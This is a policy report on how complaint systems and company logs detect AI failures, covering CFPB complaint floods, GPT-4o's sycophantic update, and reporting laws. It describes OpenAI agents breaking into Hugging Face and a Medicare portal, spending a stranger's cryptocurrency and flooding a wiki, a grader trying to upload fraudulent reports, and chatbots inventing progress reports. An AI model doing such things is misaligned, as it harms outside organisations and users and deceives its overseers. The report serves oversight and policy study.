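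The CFPB received 352,400 complaints in 2019, 1.66 million in 2023, 3.19 million in 2024 and 6.64 million in 2025, according to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). About 5.8 million of the 2025 complaints, or 88 percent, concerned credit reporting. The CFPB attributes the increase to overlapping causes: credit repair companies that use the complaint system as part of their business, social media influencers who urge followers to file, AI tools that may act for an individual, and new businesses that dispute accurate entries to raise credit scores.

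#### How much of it is copied?

*How the CFPB Complaint Database Was Overrun* (McKenna, 2026) compared all 3.8 million complaint narratives that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published between March 2015 and July 2026. McKenna, a fraud researcher who prepared the study with an AI model, found that 43 percent were word-for-word copies of at least one other complaint. In 2025 the share was 59.3 percent. One template, a privacy notice citing a section of federal credit law, had appeared 93,287 times since April 2022, according to *How Copy-Paste Credit Washers Wrecked The CFPB Database*, an article on McKenna's blog, FrankonFraud.

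These figures cover only published narratives. The agency received more complaints in 2025 than the total number of narratives it published in eleven years, so the share of copies among all complaints could be higher or lower.

A copied complaint can still be true. Someone with a real error on a credit report may borrow a template because it cites the right law. Companies closed 40 percent of the 2025 credit reporting complaints with non-monetary relief, such as correcting a record, which suggests that many complaints had merit. But a bureau might delete a disputed entry because that is cheaper than investigating it, and the CFPB found that companies had been using different definitions of this kind of relief.

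The evidence of fraud is also uneven. Companies returned about 469,800 complaints because they suspected the consumer of fraud, but one credit bureau made more than 90 percent of those returns. The total may reflect that bureau's policy as much as the complaints themselves.

Nobody has published a count of AI-written complaints. In its report, the CFPB blames large language models and AI agents for helping "bad actors" flood the system but gives no figure. McKenna's search for identical text can't supply one either, because people can copy text without AI, and a language model could easily word each complaint differently. As more people use AI to write, such a search could find fewer copies even if as many complaints kept arriving.

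#### The agency's response

In February 2026 the CFPB added notices telling people to dispute an error with the credit bureau before complaining to the agency. It also began requiring them to attest that their complaints are true, as National Mortgage News' *CFPB warns consumers about filing credit bureau disputes* reported. Users who create an account must now verify an email address and a mobile number, and third parties must disclose their involvement. The agency also plans to check postal addresses. It is considering a new response category that would let credit bureaus return a complaint if the consumer had not disputed the error with them first. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Announces Major Overhaul of Consumer Complaint System* (2026) calls this perhaps the most consequential change.

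These measures should make it harder to file under a false identity, but they won't stop a real person from pasting in a template. They may also discourage people with genuine complaints. The consumer advocacy group NCLC called the required statements onerous and legally dubious in *Despite new hurdles, consumers should continue to submit complaints* (2026). The group also said the notices weren't limited to credit reporting errors, while the law firm Cooley, in *CFPB Adds Disclosures to Consumer Complaint Portal*, read them as apparently covering only complaints about inaccurate or incomplete credit reports.

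If complaints fall after these changes, the drop won't show how much of the earlier surge was spurious, because the new rules change how likely everyone is to file a complaint. The agency says it cannot treat the data as a reliable representation of the market without fixes.

Sorting complaints after they arrive would burden honest consumers less. McKenna's most cautious method groups 1,328,263 complaints into 6,683 template families, averaging about 200 each. An analyst could track each family separately and run the usual tests on the remaining complaints. For complaints that AI has reworded, the analyst would have to compare the facts. Twelve polished accounts with different dates and chatbot replies are better evidence than 12 that repeat one general accusation.

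### Estimating harm and exposure separately

Cleaning complaint data can't supply the missing exposure figure. Mengesha and colleagues therefore look for other data on both harm and exposure, and treat the number of recorded incidents mainly as a minimum.

Their method starts with a narrow question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them, what counts as harm and over what period. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure for two periods, using the best evidence available:

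| Tier | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | A direct measurement from an authoritative source |
| 2 | An estimate that combines several partial sources |
| 3 | A range from experts |
| 4 | None good enough, so the analyst declines to estimate |

The fourth tier applies when experts can't agree or when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. Otherwise, the analyst divides harm by exposure and classifies the trend. The problem is "Escalating" if exposure and harm per exposure are both rising, "Mitigating" if exposure is rising but harm per exposure is falling, "Concentrating" if exposure is falling but harm per exposure is rising, and "Receding" if both are falling.

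#### Chatbots and self-harm

The main example is conversations in which US users seek support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Mengesha and colleagues compared how many of these conversations in 2024 and in 2025 involved a chatbot encouraging the user or failing to discourage them.

They had no direct measurement, so they built an estimate from public figures. They started with the number of weekly ChatGPT users, the share in the United States and ChatGPT's share of chatbot traffic, then applied OpenAI's figure that 0.15 percent of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning. They also converted OpenAI's published test results on response quality into rough failure rates of 60 percent until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent from October.

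| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a bad response (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

The result was "Mitigating", meaning chatbots became safer per conversation while the total number of bad responses grew. Incident counts would have given a very different impression. A search of the AI Incident Database found cases representing 2 harms in 2024 and at least 10,014 in 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from two general entries, one based on OpenAI's own statement about users in distress.

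To allow for error, the researchers assumed that each harm estimate could be off by a factor of 2 and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. They drew many random values within those ranges and classified each draw. They then lowered the weights to reflect doubt about the direction of the trends. "Mitigating" received 58.6 percent, "Unclassifiable" 31.6 percent and "Escalating" 9.8 percent. Before that last adjustment, about 82 percent of the draws fell in "Mitigating", according to a calculation from the same inputs, so the published figure is deliberately cautious.

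The direction of the result is more believable than the totals. OpenAI measured its failure rates on "challenging" conversations, so applying them to every conversation about suicide probably overstates the number of bad responses in both years. If the overstatement is similar each year, the trend is still right. Many of the 4 million bad responses may also have had no effect on the user.

The estimate's reliance on one company is a more serious weakness. OpenAI's share of users fell from around 80 percent to around 60 percent over the two years, and the estimate assumes that its rivals' chatbots improved at the same pace. Companion apps popular with teenagers could have become more dangerous without changing the result. Annual totals also hide short-lived failures. An update that made a chatbot worse for three weeks in April would barely change the year's average, but well-coded weekly complaints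 might reveal it.

#### When the data are too thin

The answer is firmer for self-driving vehicles, where the data are better. Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, using reports that companies must file with NHTSA. They estimated that the vehicles' mileage grew from about 57 million to 187 million. The crash rate therefore fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles, and "Mitigating" received 91 percent.

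They declined to classify several other problems, including data breaches that attackers using AI caused at large financial companies. Recorded breaches at those companies fell from 117 to 50, but breaches across the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The counts for large companies came from a small and changing set of contributors, and nobody knows how many attacks failed.

The AI Incident Database suggested that wrongful arrests after false facial recognition matches rose from 6 cases in 2022 to between 15 and 71 in 2024, while the American Civil Liberties Union had documented two in each of those years. No one keeps a full count of searches by state and local police, who run most of them. Police use of the technology is probably growing, but researchers could not tell whether wrongful arrests were growing faster or more slowly than that use.

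## Which AI failures complaints can and cannot reveal

Someone arrested after a false facial recognition match may never learn that software picked out their photo. If they complain, it will probably be about the police. No statistical test can find an AI failure in complaints that don't mention AI, so a complaint repository can reveal these failures only when the people affected know or suspect that AI was involved.

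### How a model differs from a car or an implant

People who complained about a 2003 Saturn Ion were describing much the same car, but a chatbot changes while people are using it. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI did not announce the April 2025 update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. A user who noticed something wrong that week could have given the regulator the right product and date, but probably not the version. Cars that receive software updates have the same problem, which is why NHTSA had to ask Tesla for version numbers.

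The same input can also produce different outputs. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, and a chatbot's answer may depend on earlier conversations with the same user. A service manager confirmed the fault in a Cobalt by putting a knee against the keychain, which made the engine die. When a company repeats a user's question to a chatbot and gets a harmless answer, it has much weaker evidence about whether a fault exists. If the harmful answer comes up once in 1,000 tries, someone who asks 20 times has a 98 percent chance of never seeing it, and would need about 3,000 tries for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. At that rate, a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could still give a great many harmful answers.

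Many products may run on one model. Ford's customers could read the name Firestone on their tires, but someone who uses chatbots from a bank, an airline and a pharmacy may have no way to tell that all three run on the same model. If an update to that model caused one complaint about each of 50 companies, a regulator could easily mistake them for 50 unrelated problems. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the evidence may be split among cloud providers, software developers and the businesses that use their products, so none of them sees all of it.

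Finally, the person harmed may not know that AI was involved, or may never have been a customer. In August 2025 Australian academics reportedly found invented references and a misstated court judgment in a report on welfare compliance that the government had bought from Deloitte for 439,000 Australian dollars. Deloitte acknowledged only later that it had used generative AI in preparing the report, according to the AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* page. Welfare recipients had the most to lose from a bad report, but they had not hired Deloitte or used the software. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that the people harmed in AI incidents are often outsiders rather than users of the system.

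### Four groups of failure

These differences affect some failures much more than others. The table sorts failures by what people outside the company can see.

| What outsiders can see | Example | Likeliest detector |
|---|---|---|
| The failure, and that the AI caused it | A chatbot promises to work in the background and never delivers | Users, through complaints, the company's feedback buttons or social media |
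| The failure, but not that the AI caused it | A consultant's report cites works that don't exist | An expert or journalist who looks into the cause |
| Only single cases of a pattern | A screening tool rejects one group of applicants too often | An audit, or an analysis of the company's records |
| Nothing | An agent gets around a website's access controls | The developer's logs, or the website's security staff |

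Complaints reveal AI failures best when the user can see what the AI did wrong. People who see a failure but don't blame the AI may still complain, but about a different company and a different cause. A reader who knows how chatbots fail could sometimes recognize a chatbot error from the complaint, for example if it describes invented references, but most unexplained errors leave no such clue.

Bias is even harder to detect through complaints, because victims cannot identify it from their own cases. Suppose a tool screens 1,000 applicants from each of two equally qualified groups, and rejects 200 from one group and 300 from the other. About 100 people in the second group would not have been rejected at the first group's rate, but none of the 300 can tell whether they are one of the 100, because each has received only an ordinary rejection. An auditor who has both totals can see the problem,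 since chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a million times. Publishing such an audit can also lead to a remedy. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a case in which AI providers narrowed the gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit made those gaps public.

People may see the same failure differently. A chatbot's flattery is obvious to a user who finds it ridiculous, but may be welcome to one who wants to believe it.

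### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, an update made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI published a detailed account a week later, and The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported the announcement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that completes the timeline:

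| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | OpenAI starts releasing the update |
| Friday, April 25 | OpenAI completes the release |
| Sunday, April 27 | OpenAI concludes that the behavior falls short and, late that night, changes the model's standing instructions to limit it |
| Monday, April 28 | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version |
| Tuesday, April 29 | Altman announces that free users have the previous version back and that paying users will follow that day |

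OpenAI therefore needed about three days to act and five to finish. No regulator in the earlier cases came close to that speed.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style and did not identify the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because users in a small trial seemed to like it. The public reacted within days. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes concern among users, AI experts and former executives, including reports that ChatGPT was supporting delusions. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, had already heard from several journalists by April 30.

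It is unclear how much credit the people who posted about the problem deserve. OpenAI writes that it spent the weekend monitoring early use and internal signals, including user feedback, but does not say which of these persuaded it.

#### What the tests missed

OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behavior had generally looked good. None of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users, but flattery can harm well-meaning users.

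User feedback may have made the problem worse. The update added a training signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and OpenAI believes this probably amplified the flattery, because users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. A company that counts ratings can therefore reward the failure it hopes to catch. A written complaint is harder to misread because the writer has to state what was wrong, but a user who enjoys the flattery has no reason to write one.

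#### Could complaints to a regulator have helped?

Complaints to the FTC could hardly have revealed the problem with the GPT‑4o update in time. The 93 complaints that Gizmodo reported over a year average one or two every five days. If the update had tripled that rate, the agency would have received about four in the five days before OpenAI finished reversing it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

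Social media was faster because the failure was widespread and easy to demonstrate. Anyone could try the chatbot and post a screenshot, and the results were often funny. People are much less likely to post about a rare failure that has hurt someone in their family. The FTC received its first known complaint involving ChatGPT and a delusion in March, before the update, so the danger was not confined to those five days in April. A complaint system has a better chance of catching a slower problem like that one.

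### Agents that entered other organizations' systems

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, for example by browsing websites and running code. In 2026, several agents that OpenAI was training or testing entered outside systems without permission. These cases are the best evidence of who notices when an agent exceeds its authority, though they are not behavioral failures in the strict sense because OpenAI had not deployed the models for customers.

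The table draws on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026), and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

| What the agents did | When | Who found it | When others learned of OpenAI's role |
|---|---|---|---|
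| Broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data | From July 11 | Hugging Face, which disclosed an intrusion on July 16 | July 21 |
| Broke into an Australian Medicare statistics portal | June 19 | OpenAI, by August 12 | September 10, by email |
| Spent money from someone else's cryptocurrency wallet | June 26 | OpenAI, in September | Mid-October |
| Left about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers | Before September | Outside researchers, who reported it on September 4 | September 4 |

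#### Hugging Face

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion three days before a security alert led OpenAI to trace it to its own agents. OpenAI made the connection on July 20 and announced it the next day. One of its teams had seen warning signs in late May, when an agent broke the rules by accessing the internet and took part in an improvised message board, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not recognize the significance of those signs. Something similar happened at NHTSA with GM's ignition switch, when two employees read the trooper's report but nobody followed up on it.

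#### The Medicare portal

The agent in the Medicare case was researching medical spending. On June 19 it got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, so patients had nothing to notice or complain about.

OpenAI found the breach up to 54 days after it happened, when its security team reviewed billions of past training and test runs. It took at least 29 more days to tell Services Australia. It emailed an address that *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) describes as general, and which the agency used for security tips from the public. Agency staff read the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on September 15. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email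 arrived.

*Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) reports Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's complaint about how long OpenAI had taken. OpenAI apologized on September 28, in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), for both the unauthorized access and its response. OpenAI was responsible for much of the delay, but the last part of it is a familiar problem in complaint systems. An urgent report arrived through a channel for voluntary tips and waited until someone got to it.

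#### Could anyone outside have noticed?

The owner of the cryptocurrency wallet might have noticed the missing money, but would probably have reported a theft by a person. Anyone watching DSEwiki would have seen the 17,000 posts, since the site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, but would probably have taken them for spam. The researchers who made the connection rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, which is far more work than a regulator can expect from a complainant.

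Publicity then prompted disclosures that the incident alone had not. OpenAI discussed the wiki publicly only after Reuters reported on it, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. The company promised a framework for disclosing such behavior, and *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reported the first six cases under it on September 17. By October 16, OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 cases, most of which dated from May or June and were found or disclosed months later.

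Those disclosures contain evidence that no complainant could supply. In one June case, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first blocked it. The text the model produced while working, which only the developer could read, included repeated questions about whether this was ethical. An automated grader, another AI model that scored the agent's work, did not consistently flag the behavior. A grader that checks only for a correct answer can miss such behavior even when it is on record.

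OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all training and evaluation traffic of this kind. The most recent case on the page happened on October 6, so at least one case was disclosed within days. In that case, a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its own findings, which is a reason not to rely on AI graders alone.

Much of what the public knows about such agents comes from companies that chose to publish it. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list compiled mostly from public reporting, includes 21 cases from Anthropic's accounts of its own model tests, three from an OpenAI blog post and two that companies shared anonymously. Anthropic may have more cases on the list only because it publishes more. The compilers could not rule out much more severe incidents that companies had missed or not disclosed.

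### What people notice and monitors miss

Companies that sell AI services also use automated monitors, which raise an alert when, for example, too many requests fail. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft's internal incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. People reported 38.3 percent of the incidents in generative AI services and 13.7 percent of those in other cloud services, and monitors detected the rest.

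Sidhu and colleagues reasonably treat the 38.3 percent as evidence of gaps in automated detection, but it is weak evidence about complaints from the public. Both customers and Microsoft's own engineers reported incidents, and the study doesn't give separate figures for the two groups. Most of the incidents were also not behavioral failures. Among the severe incidents analyzed in depth, 49.8 percent involved degraded performance, 35.7 percent involved failed deployments, and only 14.5 percent involved invalid output, such as poor answers or a content filter that let harmful text through. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and monitors have probably improved since early 2024.

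The findings on invalid output are more relevant. Chen and colleagues write that users often identify and report it, which makes sense because a monitor that counts failed requests will miss a bad answer that arrives on time. For AI services, about 6.6 percent of people's reports were false alarms, compared with 11.0 percent of monitors' alerts. For other cloud services, monitors had the lower false-alarm rate.

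However, human reports took more sorting. Staff had to reassign 14.3 percent of them to a different team, compared with about 9 percent of monitor alerts, which usually included the name of the affected service.

### Do company logs make complaints redundant?

There is a strong case that companies' own records can reveal more AI failures than complaints to regulators do. A chatbot company can log far more than the few conversations that upset someone enough to complain to the government. Its records can also include the model version and the total number of conversations, which regulators lack and would need to calculate how often a failure occurs. Even for phantom braking, which any driver can feel, Tesla had about 22 reports for each one NHTSA received.

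Companies can now search those logs with AI. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI does it. AI models search past ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood gets worse, assess whether something ChatGPT did could have been the cause, and group similar cases. More capable models were better at this. Conversations in which the user's mood declined were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's published rules for its models. Without being told which failures to look for, the models also found differences between GPT-4o and its successors that matched what users had posted on social media.

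In one case, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work in the background and invented progress reports while the user waited for hours. FTC complainants had described the same kind of false promise in several companies' chatbots. A log search can find more cases of a failure like this than a complaint system can, and it can show how common the failure is.

#### Harm outside the conversation

But the judges can read only what is in the conversation. In another of Sheahan's examples, a user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete selected data. ChatGPT misinterpreted the ambiguous request and wrote code that deleted entire rows. OpenAI could detect the mistake because the user ran the code, lost the data and came back to complain. If the user had closed the window instead, the log would have contained only a request and a plausible answer.

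Someone who took no part in a conversation may also see its effects more clearly than the user, as the mother in Utah did. A search that starts with a worsening mood may miss such cases, because a user may feel better when a chatbot endorses a delusion. OpenAI can search for signs of psychosis in other ways, but it would still not see what happened at home.

Logs also have gaps. The judges read only conversations from users whose settings let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. When someone downloads a model and runs it on their own computer, the developer normally has no log. Closing these gaps would mean recording more private conversations, and Sidhu and colleagues note that logging user data already raises privacy concerns.

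#### An interested party

A company also decides what to look for in its logs and whom to tell. OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach about a month before it wrote to the affected agency, and it had not publicly disclosed the wiki posts when outsiders found them.

Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 AI incidents with the filings that the companies involved had made to US securities regulators. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2 percent of the incidents. For half of the incidents, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next regular filing. Disclosure depended heavily on who was likely to suffer. The filings disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67 percent of system failures, such as errors and security attacks, but for only 2 percent of harms to society, such as damage to the information people rely on.

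This doesn't prove that companies were hiding anything. Securities law requires them to disclose what matters to investors, which may not include an injury to a stranger. Companies also aren't always silent. OpenAI published its 19 cases in far more detail than any complaint could have provided. But a regulator that relied only on logs would depend on the company to recognize and report harms that may cost it no money.

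Complaints give a regulator an independent reason to ask for a company's logs. NHTSA learned about Tesla's phantom-braking records after drivers' complaints helped persuade it to open a case. The FTC can also demand records from chatbot companies.

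## What a complaint channel for AI would need

None of the three US repositories was designed for reports about what an AI system said or did. But most of what a better channel would need already exists. NHTSA publishes complaints, the FDA makes companies report injuries they learn about, and the FTC accepts complaints about almost anything. Nobody has combined these features for AI, and each one costs someone money, reduces someone's privacy or exposes someone to legal risk.

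Two proposals go furthest toward describing a complaint channel for AI. In a report that California's governor requested, Bommasani and colleagues recommend a government system that combines mandatory reports from developers with voluntary reports from users. Sidhu and colleagues propose five principles for incident reports and a template form. Both groups designed their proposals more for developers and officials than for members of the public, such as a parent with a worrying story, so the design below differs from theirs in places.

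### What the form should collect

An investigator needs to know which model produced an answer. The template from Sidhu and colleagues appears to require the model's name and version, which a developer can supply but most users cannot. A "report" button inside the chatbot could automatically add these details, the date, settings such as memory, and an identifier for the conversation. If a bank's chatbot ran on another company's model, the report could identify that model too. A regulator could then connect complaints about 50 businesses to one faulty update.

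Someone reporting from outside the app, such as a relative, could give just the product and the date. The developer would need a dated log of every update so staff could look up the version in use on that date. Sidhu and colleagues recommend keeping such a log and including changes to safety features and to the tools a model can use.

A transcript is the best evidence of what a chatbot said, but submitting one should be optional. Many people would rather give up on a complaint than send the government a conversation about suicide or their marriage. They could submit the conversation identifier instead. The company would preserve the conversation when it received the complaint, and the agency would ask for it only if it opened an investigation and the user agreed.

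The form should have only a few fixed fields. Useful ones include:

- when the event happened, separately from the filing date
- who was affected, and whether that person is the one reporting
- what followed, such as medical treatment, lost money or nothing yet
- what the chatbot did, from a short list in plain language that includes "something else"
- whether the person has also told the company

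The date of the event helps analysts recognize stimulated reporting. Sidhu and colleagues let reporters mark a date as known, estimated or unknown, so nobody has to guess or leave it blank. The question about what followed would record severity, which Sentinel's categories lack.

A narrative would cover everything else. Under the template, reporters should describe what the system did without explaining why, which is good advice for the public. But the template also appears to require a suspected cause and the reporter's full name. An ordinary user can only guess at the cause, and requiring a name would discourage people with the most sensitive complaints.

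Some people will need help to file a complaint. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines how a Dutch city discloses its use of algorithms in welfare decisions. It points out that people can recognize they have been harmed without technical or legal knowledge, but often need such knowledge to make their case. It suggests involving intermediaries such as ombudsmen, who mediate between citizens and the city. The study had only eight participants, but the Utah mother's report shows what someone other than the user can contribute. The form should therefore accept reports from relatives, doctors and advice organizations.

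### What developers should supply

Complaint counts mean little without figures on how much a product is used, and AI companies disclose little about how people use their products. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 index that scored 14 developers on transparency. The average score for information about use and its effects was 15 percent, the lowest of any area. Bommasani and colleagues suggest collecting figures from the companies that host models, which can count downloads, queries or users even when the developer has released a model for anyone to run.

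A regulator would need weekly totals for each version of a product. These totals reveal nothing about individual users, and a company that considers them a trade secret can give them to the government confidentially.

The most valuable change would be to require developers to pass on the complaints they receive. Tesla had far more complaints about phantom braking than ever reached NHTSA. Car manufacturers already send the agency quarterly complaint counts under Early Warning Reporting, but those counts were much less useful than written accounts of specific failures. AI developers should therefore forward the text of complaints within days, with names removed.

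Not every AI developer offers an obvious place to complain. Sidhu and colleagues examined the published safety frameworks of 11 AI companies. Six explicitly described reporting channels, and eight offered bug bounties, which pay people who find flaws. Companies may have feedback buttons that their frameworks don't mention, so the number of channels is probably higher.

A duty to forward complaints could give companies a reason to hide the complaint form, since a company that receives no complaints has none to forward. The agency can check for this using the question about whether the person has told the company. Tesla's records apparently included most of the complaints in NHTSA's file. If an AI developer forwarded only a fifth of the complaints that people said they had sent to both the developer and the agency, the agency would have good reason to inspect the developer's records.

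### What each change adds

In the earlier invented example, a harmful update raised relevant complaints from one a week to three, in a category with 200 unrelated ones.

Suppose forwarding raises the share of harmed people whose complaints reach the regulator from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50. Relevant complaints then rise from 20 a week to 60. Forwarding would also bring in more unrelated complaints, so the table includes an assumed twentyfold increase in those too.

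| Design | Weekly complaints before the update | After | Time until the rise stands out | Additional people harmed by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad category, no forwarding | 201 | 203 | 450 weeks | 900,000 |
| Better fields remove nine tenths of unrelated complaints | 21 | 23 | 47 weeks | 95,000 |
| Perfect sorting, no forwarding | 1 | 3 | 4 weeks | 8,000 |
| Forwarding into the broad category | 4,020 | 4,060 | 23 weeks | 45,000 |
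| Forwarding and better fields | 420 | 460 | 2 to 3 weeks | 5,000 |
| Forwarding and perfect sorting | 20 | 60 | Less than a week | Under 2,000 |

In the last row, a week with 60 complaints would occur less than once in a trillion weeks at the old rate. Two days of complaints would probably be enough to detect the increase, since the regulator would have about 17 when it expected about 6. Detecting it that quickly depends on developers forwarding complaints immediately. A quarterly schedule like the one for car manufacturers would eliminate nearly all of the speed advantage.

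Forwarding without better sorting is less dependable than the table suggests, because ordinary drift in the unrelated complaints could still hide the rise.

The forwarding duty would also need to start well before anyone relied on the counts. If it began in the same month as the update, complaints would jump from 1 to 60, and nobody could tell how much of the jump came from the duty rather than the update.

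Even a clear rise from 20 to 60 has several possible explanations. Usage figures would show whether the chatbot had simply gained users.

Recording the model's version number in each complaint helps a regulator rule out publicity as the cause of a rise in complaints. Suppose the developer gives an update to a random half of its users first. If the update is harmful enough to triple complaints, the regulator should get about 10 a week about the old version and 30 about the new one. By chance alone, at least 30 of 40 complaints would be about the new version only about once in 900 tries. If a news story had tripled reporting instead, there would be about 30 complaints about each version.

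Transcripts help an investigator decide later whether the 60 complaints describe the same failure, but they add nothing to these counts.

### What the agency should do with reports

Someone has to read the complaints. At 15 minutes each, 60 a week would take 15 hours, which one person could easily do. The 4,060 unsorted complaints would take about 1,000 hours, or a week's work for 25 full-time staff. Software could do the first sorting, as long as people regularly checked a random sample of what it had set aside. Shortly before the GM recall, NHTSA's first screener set aside nearly all the complaints about the affected cars.

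Many complaints will belong with another agency. Bommasani and colleagues recommend sharing reports with agencies that have the relevant expertise and legal powers, which may make new AI-specific powers unnecessary. A complaint about a driver-assistance system should go to NHTSA, and one about diagnostic software to the FDA. Each referral needs a named recipient, a case number and a deadline for reply. Without these, it could go unread, as OpenAI's email to Services Australia did for a day and a half.

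Bommasani and colleagues note that citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to identify harms from technology. If the complaint file were closed to the public, they couldn't get the kind of help that the Wisconsin trooper got from NHTSA's website. The agency could publish the fixed fields, weekly usage figures where the company permits it, and narratives with identifying details removed, but it should keep transcripts private.

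People who report should also hear back. Some patients stop reporting drug reactions because nobody answered them the first time. A receipt with a case number would let people add information later, which Sidhu and colleagues consider essential because facts emerge gradually. The agency could also notify people automatically when it groups their complaint with others or closes the case. This would cost little and might make them more likely to report again.

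### Which existing channels would accept a user's report?

#### California and New York

California's SB 53 created a government reporting portal for AI that is open to the public. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the web page for the portal, invites members of the public as well as developers to report "critical safety incidents" confidentially to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. But California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines these very narrowly. An incident has to involve a frontier model, meaning one trained with an extremely large amount of computing power, and be one of the following:

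- someone gaining access to, altering or stealing the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output), resulting in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds
- loss of control of the model, causing death or injury
- the model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

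An ordinary user will almost never see any of these. The Utah mother's complaint would not qualify, because she reported no death or injury and nothing suggested that OpenAI had lost control of its model. The law does not define "loss of control", so even a suicide that a chatbot had encouraged might not count, depending on how the state interpreted the term.

The law lists four items for the portal: the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it was connected to the developer's internal use of the model. Few members of the public could make the legal judgment needed to explain why an incident qualifies. The list does not include the model's name or version. The state must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public.

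SB 53 also helps users by requiring a developer that releases a new or substantially modified frontier model to publish a way for people to contact it. The Utah mother could have used one. But the developer has no duty to forward the messages it receives, and a small update might not count as a substantial modification.

The definition has also excluded serious incidents. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the state said the event did not meet the reporting threshold.

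California may expand its incident reporting rules, as recommendations the state published in November 2026 propose (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). The state's announcement is mainly about containing and shutting down dangerous models, so a new definition of an incident seems more likely to cover break-ins than bad advice. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, treats how to sort incident information as a choice California still has to make.

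New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition, according to Sidhu and colleagues, so it would exclude the same complaints. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives large developers 72 hours to report instead of California's 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would also set a 72-hour deadline. Three of the bill's four reporting triggers require no actual harm, according to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*.

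#### The European Union and the OECD

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems. Sidhu and colleagues give the deadlines as 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other cases. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to one person's health, so it is much broader than California's.

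However, a system usually counts as high-risk because of its intended use, such as in education or the courts, so a general chatbot may not qualify. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the EU has also delayed the obligations for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Article 73 will probably produce few reports before then.

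Article 85 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to complain to the national authority that supervises AI products. Bommasani and colleagues describe this as a right to complain about infringements of the Act, so a user can complain if they can connect a chatbot's behavior to a broken rule. But harmful output doesn't always break a rule. Gardhouse and colleagues add that enforcement is divided between national authorities and the EU's AI Office, and that governments struggle to pay for the technical expertise it needs.

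The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, has published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria. It covers direct and indirect harm to a person's health and lets people filing reports identify affected groups such as children. The Utah mother's complaint could fit if the advice had harmed her son's health. But the framework is a standard for other organizations' forms, so she would still need an agency to send her complaint to.

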